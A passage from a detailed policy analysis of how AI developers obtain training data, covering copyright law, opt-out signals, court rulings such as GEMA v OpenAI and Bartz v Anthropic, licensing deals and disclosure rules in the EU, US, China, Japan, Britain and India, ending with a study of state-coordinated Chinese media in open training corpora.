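This summary is a poor way for rights holders to check whether developers respected their opt-outs, though Cornelißen reports that Szpunar points to it as the way to do so. A small newspaper may not reach the top tenth, and a large one that is listed can't tell which articles the developer took or whether it took them before the opt-out. If the text came from copies on other sites, the newspaper's own domain would not appear. Still, the summary gives the public more information than the Chinese standard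 does.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit themselves to:

- keep a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it
- bypass no paywalls or other technical barriers when crawling, and leave out websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers
- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
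- take steps to stop models from reproducing protected works in their answers
- give rights holders a contact and a way to complain

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign at all, and no leading Chinese developer had joined. A company that stays out still has to meet the Act's duties and must show some other way of doing so. (More than 180 organisations had signed a code by the end of July 2026, but that one concerns the labelling of AI-generated content.)

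The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain to the Office about that company's copyright policy. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

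These powers are still new, and in October 2026 the rules on time limits for fines were only a draft. The draft would give the AI Office five years to act, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine for a copyright failing. So far, European courts have done more than the regulator to define what developers may do.

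### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). On 11 November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court's central finding was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although the models store numbers rather than text. The court treated this memorisation as a copy under copyright law, and the answers containing the lyrics as further copies.

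OpenAI relied on the German version of Article 4. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court considered memorisation and output to be outside the exception. The exception permits copies made to analyse works, such as the copies in a training corpus. A lyric that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis, and it can replace the original. On this reasoning, an opt-out makes no difference to a memorised work, and GEMA could have won even if it had never reserved its rights.

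The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and answers or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI must also disclose how much it earned from the lyrics and pay damages. An output filter could stop a chatbot from reciting a song, but to remove the copy from the parameters, a developer would have to alter the model or train a new one. Compliance is harder for the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

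OpenAI appealed the judgment in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The case covers only nine songs. The first court chose not to ask the EU Court of Justice for guidance, but the higher court may still do so.

### Like Company v Google

The EU Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI. The case concerns an article published in July 2023 on one of Like Company's free, advertising-funded news sites. The article reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarise it, and the summary included a 25-metre pool and a public controversy that were not in the original (Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

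Like Company claims that Google infringed its press publisher's right, a separate right over the online use of news, and does not claim copyright in the articles. In April 2025, a Budapest court put four questions to the EU Court, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, and Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November.

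Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the training questions, because there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He adds for completeness that the exception generally permits training, but describes this view as partly provisional.

The Advocate General's main advice concerns live retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question. According to the summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot can infringe a publisher's right if it gets round a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Like Company's dolphin example probably fails this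 test.

Szpunar thinks his reading leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news and publishers can block them. Schrepel (2026) replies in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the opinion itself undermines this claim. Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also disappear from search results. The publisher would then lose readers, while Google could get the same story from another newspaper. This objection is strong for live retrieval but weaker for training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse training and stay in the search engine.

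The judges began deliberating in November 2026. They often follow an Advocate General's advice but don't have to. If they follow Szpunar's advice and leave the training questions aside, the EU's highest court will still not have issued a binding ruling on AI training.

### When copies remain elsewhere

Suppose a newspaper blocks all AI crawlers after publishing 100,000 articles, then publishes another 20,000. Older crawls hold 70,000 articles from its website. News portals and other sites carry copies of a quarter of all its articles, spread evenly over the years.

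A developer that obeys the newspaper's robots.txt today but uses the older crawls and the other sites still gets 82,500 articles, or 69 percent of the total. If it also removes the newspaper's domain from the older crawls, it still has the 30,000 copies on other sites, or 25 percent.

In China, the rule that applies to the older crawls depends on their form. If a crawl is only a list of web addresses, the developer must download the pages itself and respect the newspaper's current refusal. If it is a ready-made file of text, the rule for open datasets applies. The dataset's licence cannot give away the newspaper's rights, but the rule on robots.txt is in the clause on data that developers collect themselves. A company could therefore pass that part of an assessment with all 70,000 articles in its corpus. The newspaper would then have to rely on the general ban on infringement, and how that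 ban applies to training is unsettled.

European law is uncertain in a different way. The older copies may have been lawful, since the newspaper had not objected when the crawler made them, and Article 4 lets people keep copies for as long as the mining requires. But preparing a new model means copying the text again, which suggests the newspaper's current objection should count. The code of practice doesn't resolve this, because its commitments on opt-outs cover a signatory's own crawling, not datasets it gets from others.

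Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works, so the newspaper's objection arguably covers copies of its articles on other sites. But a crawler visiting a portal reads only that portal's robots.txt. If the portal is a pirate site, the developer has no lawful access and should leave the copy out. If the newspaper has licensed the portal and the portal's robots.txt allows crawling, the developer may have no practical way of learning about the objection.

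Developers can do more than the minimum. The Swiss team behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, applied sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls from earlier years. This covers the 70,000 old pages but not the 30,000 copies. To find the copies, a developer would have to compare its corpus with the newspaper's articles, which the developer isn't supposed to have. The newspaper could supply digital fingerprints of its articles instead, but these would miss rewritten versions, and copyright does not protect the facts in them.

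Such leaks lend some support to *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief paid for by Meta. The brief argues that training is not necessarily the best stage to protect creators, since copyright still applies to what a model produces. But that protection would not help a newspaper whose reporting improves a chatbot's knowledge without ever appearing word for word. Biga also accepts that an opt-out needs standard, machine-readable signals to work.

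### How far robots.txt has spread, and who obeys it

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) has the most detailed count, from April 2024. It used archived robots.txt files and terms of use to follow 14,000 domains back to 2016. The domains are sources for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training corpora made from Common Crawl.

Restrictions rose suddenly in mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could use to block their AI crawlers. Within a year, the share of text that came from sites completely barring at least one AI organisation rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent.

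These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as restricted if it bars a single organisation. In the largest C4 sites, the differences were wide:

| Crawler | Share of text it may not collect, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9 percent |
| Anthropic | 13.3 percent |
| Common Crawl | 13.3 percent |
| Google's AI crawler | 9.8 percent |
| Cohere | 4.9 percent |
| Meta | 4.1 percent |
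| Google Search | 1.0 percent |

Publishers probably knew OpenAI's name and copied one another's robots.txt files. They are unlikely to have objected to OpenAI six times as strongly as to Meta. Sites' terms of use were stricter than their robots.txt files and often contradicted them. The terms restricted crawling for about 45 percent of the text in C4, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore these terms.

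With a shared signal, websites might no longer need to list each AI company separately. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training, based on a draft standard by an Anthropic employee (Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Anthropic also backs the entry. A site can use it to refuse training on everything except, say, its press releases. An existing rule that blocks all crawlers does not count as the new entry, so site owners have to add it. Those who use Microsoft's older opt-outs will lose them on 1 March 2027 unless they switch, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

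None of the first three companies had implemented the signal when they announced it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and gives a date only as "the coming months". Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on the companies to honour it. In Europe, a company that ignored the signal could lose the protection of Article 4, so the signal may have more force there than "voluntary" suggests.

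There is less evidence on whether AI developers respect opt-outs. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers, found that about 13 percent of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its count includes bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, so the figure doesn't measure crawling for training alone. Site owners also can't tell from their logs when a crawler is pretending to be an ordinary browser, or when a developer gets the page from someone else.

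If developers obey robots.txt, the mix of text they can train on changes. News sites, forums and social media imposed most of the new restrictions. Among the largest sites, nearly 45 percent of news text was on sites that barred an AI crawler in April 2024, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Longpre and colleagues expect the training data of developers who comply to shift towards the websites of organisations and online shops. When the Apertus researchers trained small models with and without the restricted sites, general knowledge hardly differed, but leaving out major publishers weakened the models in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

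General tests may miss a change in political coverage. Suppose state-run outlets supply 10 percent of the news in a corpus and leave their sites open to crawlers, while other newspapers withdraw 45 percent of the total. The state-run share of the remaining news rises from 10 to 18 percent. A count of robots.txt files could show whether state-run outlets leave their sites open more often than other newspapers do.

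## Licences, lawsuits and exceptions in the United States, Britain, Japan and India

In the United States, no regulator inspects training data before a chatbot goes on sale, and a robots.txt file does not settle whether copying a page is lawful. Developers judge that themselves, and courts review the decision only if a rights holder sues. Japan has a broad copyright exception that predates chatbots, while Britain has still not agreed on one. In India, a government committee wants to let developers copy every work they can lawfully read and pay for it later.

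### The fair use test

An American developer that copies without a licence relies on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

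Under the first factor, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose rather than simply substituting for the original. Courts have no formula for weighing the factors and judge each use separately, so a company can copy the same book lawfully for one purpose and unlawfully for another.

Training involves several rounds of copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described four copies of each book that Anthropic chose for training its Claude models. Engineers made a working copy, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a copy converted into tokens. The authors suing Anthropic argued that the finished model held a fourth, compressed copy. Alsup assumed they were right and still ruled that the training was fair use.

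The Munich court in GEMA's case against OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about memorised song lyrics. Both the laws and the facts differ. ChatGPT had recited the lyrics to users, whereas Anthropic's filters stopped Claude from reproducing the books, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached the public. Alsup wrote that such output would make it "a different case". American developers therefore have a legal reason to filter their models' output.

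### Three rulings on training

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models in the same week of June 2025. The first appeals court ruling on AI training came in September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine.

| | Bartz v Anthropic | Kadrey v Meta | Thomson Reuters v Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company copied | Whole books | Whole books | 2,243 short summaries of legal points |
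| How it got them | Pirate libraries; later, printed books it bought and scanned | Pirate libraries | Contractors took them from Westlaw, a legal database |
| What it built | Claude, a chatbot | Llama, a family of language models | A search engine that quoted court opinions |
| Market harm | None that counts from training; lost sales from piracy | Too little evidence | A direct competitor to Westlaw |
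| Result | Training fair; pirate library not | Fair, including the downloads | Not fair |

Anthropic obtained more than seven million pirated copies of books. A co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021, and the company later took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it turned to buying printed books, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw them away.

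Alsup approved the scanning because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic owned. He did not approve the pirated library, which Anthropic meant to keep "forever", including books it had decided never to use for training. By his reasoning, a developer can lawfully buy a used novel for a few dollars, scan it and train on it, and the author earns nothing from the sale.

Meta also took books from pirate libraries, but Judge Vince Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training. He found the piracy relevant but said it did not "move the needle", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it was on sale, but he did not rest his decision on that view, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Chhabria's ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued,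 according to Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc*, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

### What counts as market harm

The writers who sued Anthropic argued that AI-written books would compete with theirs. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing because a language model can produce "literally millions of secondary works" in very little time, as Legal Newsline quotes him. He called this harm market dilution. It might prevent an unknown novelist from finding enough readers to keep writing, though a famous one might not notice it.

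Meta won anyway, because the writers suing it had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). According to Publishers Weekly, Chhabria noted that the writers had not even raised this harm in their complaint, and he expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win often.

That evidence will be hard to gather. A romance writer could show that sales of human-written romances fell as AI-written ones multiplied, while sales held up in genres with few AI books. But the writer would also have to link the fall to one company's copying, and a model trained on other people's romances, or on none published after 1930, might flood the same market. Chhabria is right that the scale is new, but his theory works better for a class of authors than for thirteen individual plaintiffs.

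Lost licence fees are the other disputed kind of harm. Authors say that a developer who copies for free destroys a market in training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it, and Chhabria agreed. Arguments on both sides are circular, because a rights holder loses a fee only if the developer owed one, which is what the court has to decide. In the Ross case, a judge in Delaware initially left market harm to a jury, but changed course in 2025 and counted lost data licensing as part of that harm, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

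### The Ross appeal

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the summaries its editors write above each opinion. The best answers were usually the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

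In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the Third Circuit that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw used headnotes to help lawyers find law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", even though no customer of Ross ever saw a headnote. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

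The appeal judges were also stricter about the third fair-use factor, the amount copied. The Delaware judge had counted it in Ross's favour because the headnotes never appeared in Ross's answers, but the Third Circuit counted it against Ross because each headnote was a complete work and Ross had not needed to copy any of them. Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. China's chatbot standard addresses this risk in advance by requiring evidence of origin from data suppliers, whereas in the United States the developer has to think of asking for it.

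The ruling's reach is unclear. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists three differences between Ross and the chatbot cases: Ross's AI generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed directly with the source of its data. The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, where Anthropic and Meta were sued. Lawyers still expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

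Rights holders and their critics have drawn opposite lessons from Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, states his in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection is somewhat persuasive for one-sentence summaries of legal rules but hardly applies to novels.

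The decision seems most dangerous for a developer that trains a specialised product on a competitor's material, such as a medical reference assistant trained on a medical reference work. The developer of a general chatbot has a stronger argument that it uses the material for a new purpose, but that argument weakens each time it sells the chatbot as a replacement for a particular publication.

### The Anthropic settlement

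Anthropic settled before the trial that Alsup had ordered over the pirated library. On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement and entered judgment, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and dozens of similar cases are pending (Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026)).

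The sum per work depends on how many people claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan:

| | |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and awards to the three lead authors | $122,461,308 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Works claimed, out of 482,460 eligible | 440,490 |
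| Payment per work | $3,127 |

If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split the money equally, so the author receives about $1,560. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees, but the judge allowed $101.6 million, or 3.75 times the estimated value of their working hours (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín approves historic Bartz v. Anthropic Class Action settlement* (2026)).

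The threat of statutory damages explains the size of the deal. An American court can award $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum reserved for wilful infringement, and the copyright owner does not have to prove any lost sales. For 482,460 works, damages could range from about $362 million to $72 billion. American law leaves developers free to assemble the data they want, but some mistakes can be ruinously expensive. By comparison, the operator of the Ultraman image generator in China had to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

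The settlement excludes books whose copyright was not registered in time, which shut out many authors whose work Anthropic had downloaded. It covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but does not have to retrain any model. Courthouse News reported in May that 350 class members had opted out, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since joined in new lawsuits.

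Three appeals followed the final approval. Two come from law firms that want a share of the fees, so they may not affect what authors receive. The third is more serious because a class member, who filed it on 31 August, challenges the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. According to the court's docket, she was told to refile it in the proper form. Payments to class members are due only after any appeals end, and Anthropic is paying the settlement in instalments, the last of which is $450 million in September 2027 (AI Law Wiki (2026)).

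### The private market for training licences

Lawsuits have made licences more attractive as legal protection. The biggest buyers are AI developers, and the biggest sellers are news groups, academic publishers, image libraries and online forums. Most prices are known only from press reports or company accounts.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits |
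| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Selected older non-fiction | $5,000 per book for three years |

The HarperCollins price is higher than the Anthropic payment, so authors in the settlement will get less for a pirated book than others got for a temporary licence. The comparison is rough because HarperCollins's buyer chose the books it wanted, while Anthropic took whole libraries.

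Developers cannot buy an entire corpus at such prices. A corpus the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 14.8 trillion tokens, would take 148 million books of 100,000 tokens each, which would cost $740 billion at $5,000 per book. Developers can therefore license only a small, carefully chosen part of their pretraining data, and the rest has to come from material that is free or that they believe they may copy without paying.

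Negotiating licences is expensive too. Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, who sent publishers "an email or two" about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Meta also tried to negotiate licences but gave up because licensing was "more difficult than anticipated". One difficulty is that an author may have kept the right the publisher would need to sell.

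Collective licences reduce this cost because one organisation can act for thousands of rights holders. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, added internal AI use to its annual corporate licence in 2024. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was preparing a licence for generative AI training. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that several web publishers launched in September 2025, lets a site attach licence terms to its robots.txt file and join a collective that negotiates for its members.

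Other schemes charge for each visit. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, began testing "pay per crawl". When an AI crawler requests a page from a participating site, Cloudflare responds with a price and provides the page only if the crawler's operator pays. A local newspaper can take part without hiring a lawyer. But the fee covers only access, so the site earns nothing from a developer that already has its articles from an earlier crawl.

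Developers favour sellers with large archives and clear ownership, and material that competitors lack, such as recent news, specialist books and long human conversations. A small publisher in a minority language is unattractive to them on all these counts, whatever its value to readers. Licensing could therefore tilt a corpus towards established English-language media without anyone intending a political effect. The size of this effect depends on whether developers repeat licensed text in training or use it only to answer questions about the day's news, and announcements of these deals often leave that unclear.

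### Who can see a private deal

A Chinese data exchange's records of a sale are open to the state but usually not to the public. An American licence is normally a confidential contract with no official record. The parties decide what to disclose, and they generally announce the partnership but not the price, the quantity of text or the permitted uses. Listed companies disclose a little more. Reddit, for example, told investors in 2024 that its data licences were worth $203 million in total over two to three years.

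Outsiders nonetheless know more about who supplied data for the leading American models than for the Chinese ones. News Corp and OpenAI both publicised their deal, but no public document ties a dataset sold on a Chinese exchange to DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi. Publicity helps American sellers attract other buyers and developers look respectable.

Lawsuits can expose much more. Court files in the Anthropic case show which pirate libraries the company used, when it downloaded them and who did it. But the disclosure was incomplete. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of the data that went into various models, then took it back, and the dispute over it was still unresolved when Alsup ruled. The settlement ended the case before a trial could reveal the rest. A government with a register could have asked for the list at any time, but would have had no duty to show it to the authors.

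### Japan's exception

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way necessary if the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. One example it lists is data analysis, which includes extracting statistical patterns from a million novels. The exception covers commercial developers, requires no payment and, unlike the European one, gives rights holders no general opt-out.

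Japan's Article 30-4 exception does not apply if any of a developer's purposes is to reproduce the expression in particular works. Someone who fine-tunes an image model on a single illustrator's drawings so that it will copy them can't rely on it. This limit does not cover a model that only picks up a general style, because copyright does not protect style.

The exception also excludes use that would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs interpreted this phrase in 2024 guidance, which does not bind the courts. Its clearest example is a database sold for data analysis, because a developer who copies it without paying takes the product the owner is selling. The agency also thought that getting round a robots.txt block could fall outside the exception if the site was likely to sell such a database. A publisher in Japan may therefore strengthen its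 position by selling training data, whereas the two judges in San Francisco gave no weight to that market.

As of late 2026, Article 30-4 is still Japan's basic rule. The best-known Japanese disputes concern what AI companies do after training. In August 2025 the newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, mainly for copying articles to answer users' questions. A ruling for the newspapers would not necessarily make training on the same articles unlawful.

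### Britain's unfinished reform

British law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed to extend it to commercial training, with an opt-out on the European model. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the plan, and only about 3 percent of those who answered the consultation's online survey supported it. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 put off the decision and required the government to report on the options within nine months. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The old law therefore still applies, and commercial training in Britain generally needs a licence.

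Developers can avoid that requirement by training elsewhere. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, alleging that the company had used millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its main claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It then argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

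The High Court rejected this in November 2025. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model that does not store the pictures is not a copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions that sometimes printed its watermark on their images. A week later, the Munich court held that a model could contain a song. The evidence in the two cases differed, but the judges also disagreed about what it means for a model to contain a work.

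Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the point. Unless a higher court disagrees with her, a strict British rule on training will mostly affect companies that train in Britain, and users there will get the same models as everyone else. China's rules avoid this gap because they apply to any service offered to the mainland public, wherever its developer assembled the training data.

### India's proposed compulsory licence

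In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, without asking permission. In return, those that sold AI products would pay a share of their worldwide revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A new non-profit body would collect the money and distribute it through the organisations that represent each kind of rights holder.

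If the rate were 1 percent, a developer earning $500 million would pay $5 million regardless of how many Indian books or songs its corpus contained. That makes payment simple, but it gives the developer no reason to use less of anyone's work. The collecting body would still have to decide how much of the $5 million should go to a film studio and how much to a Tamil poet, probably without knowing how much either had contributed to the model.

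Rights holders would be paid but would lose the power to refuse, which many of them want most. The committee argued that opt-outs help only those with the means to monitor developers, and would leave gaps in the data that Indian models depend on. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented. It preferred a free exception with an opt-out, and saw the royalty as a tax on innovation. The dispute is partly about who should bear the cost of uncertainty, because under the Indian plan developers would pay even if training would have been lawful anyway.

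The plan has not become law, and in late 2026 developers still have to rely on India's existing Copyright Act, which has no specific exception for AI training. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, in a case that directly raises the question of whether the Act allows such training.

A compulsory licence would give the state a larger role in the data trade than American or Japanese law does, because officials would set the price. They would not choose the content, and a developer would pay the same rate for a corpus full of government press releases as for one full of attacks on the government.

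### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind any generative AI system offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022. The summary has to cover twelve subjects, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be an estimate
- whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information
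- whether the developer bought or licensed any of it
- when the developer collected the data, and how it cleaned it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or aircraft operation, and defence systems made only for federal agencies. It sets no penalty of its own, so it would probably have to be enforced through California's general law on unfair business practices. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it.

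AB 2013 requires a "high-level" description, so a developer can probably comply without listing websites, whereas the European template requires developers to list the main domains. Neither disclosure would show a newspaper which of its articles a model was trained on.

AB 2013 does not restrict what a corpus contains. A developer could disclose that it trained on extremist forums and pirated novels and still comply. Authors might sue over the novels, and customers might go elsewhere, but California would not require the company to remove anything. In China, the 5 percent limit would keep the forums out of the corpus, and no rule would require the developer to tell the public why.

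### Ideological neutrality in federal purchases

The American measure closest to Chinese content rules is an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what it calls dogma.

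A company can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. The order directs agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical details where possible. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 explains which documents agencies should ask for. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for replacing its model.

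| Rule | Applies to | Regulates | Can a developer train on disfavoured material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654 | Chatbots for the mainland public | The corpus and the answers | Not if more than 5 percent of the source is bad |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians | Public description of the corpus | Yes, if it describes the data |
| The July 2025 order | Language models that federal agencies buy | The answers and their documentation | Yes |

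The order doesn't limit sources or require sampling of data. A developer could train a model on any partisan website and sell it to an agency, as long as the model's answers met the two principles. A company that doesn't want federal business can ignore the order and sell an openly partisan chatbot to everyone else.

The order's effects could still reach ordinary users. Companies prefer to maintain one model for all their customers, so a developer might change its fine-tuning for everyone to keep a government contract. The order also leaves officials to decide what is neutral, and it names only one dogma, associated with the left, which gives them reason to check for that first. In that respect, "neutral" resembles the "correct" viewpoint in China's dataset standards. But an American company can refuse the terms, criticise them in public and stay in business, while a Chinese company that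 rejects the content rules can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public.

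## Testing whether state-controlled media changes what models say

A government can influence a foreign chatbot without regulating its developer if the developer trains the model on web text that the government wrote or arranged for newspapers to publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), looked for this influence in six linked studies. The first five trace it through Chinese news text, and the sixth looks for a similar pattern in 37 other countries. The researchers acknowledge that no single study settles the matter, because each result could have an explanation other than state influence.

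### Censorship as missing text

Earlier work examined the effects of censors removing content. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts, who both later worked on the six studies, compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. They trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia, representing each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked different adjectives to ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action, and software built on them could reproduce those differences. Censorship may not explain all of the differences, because the two encyclopedias also have different writers.

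Suppose the web holds 100 articles about a protest, 20 of them official and 80 by independent writers. Censors delete 60 of the independent ones. The official share rises from 20 to 50 percent, although officials have published nothing new. A search for official text would find the same 20 articles before and after the deletions.

Waight and colleagues measured text that the state adds, so their counts leave out most of this effect, as well as articles that journalists never wrote because they expected trouble.

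### Official text in an open corpus

The researchers began with two collections of state-coordinated media. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. That study inferred which articles were scripted, so it probably misclassified some. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

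They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, which has almost 190 million Chinese documents. Their measure, cosine similarity, depends on how many five-word sequences two documents share. If no sequence repeats within a document, the score is:

s/√(a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two documents, and s is the number they share. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 400 sequences each reach that score by sharing 80. A web page that reprints a whole article also reaches it, unless the page is more than 25 times as long as the article.

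Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86 percent showed copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 percent did. Most matched pages shared only some passages with an official article.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that named a political leader or institution, the rate ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent, depending on the name.

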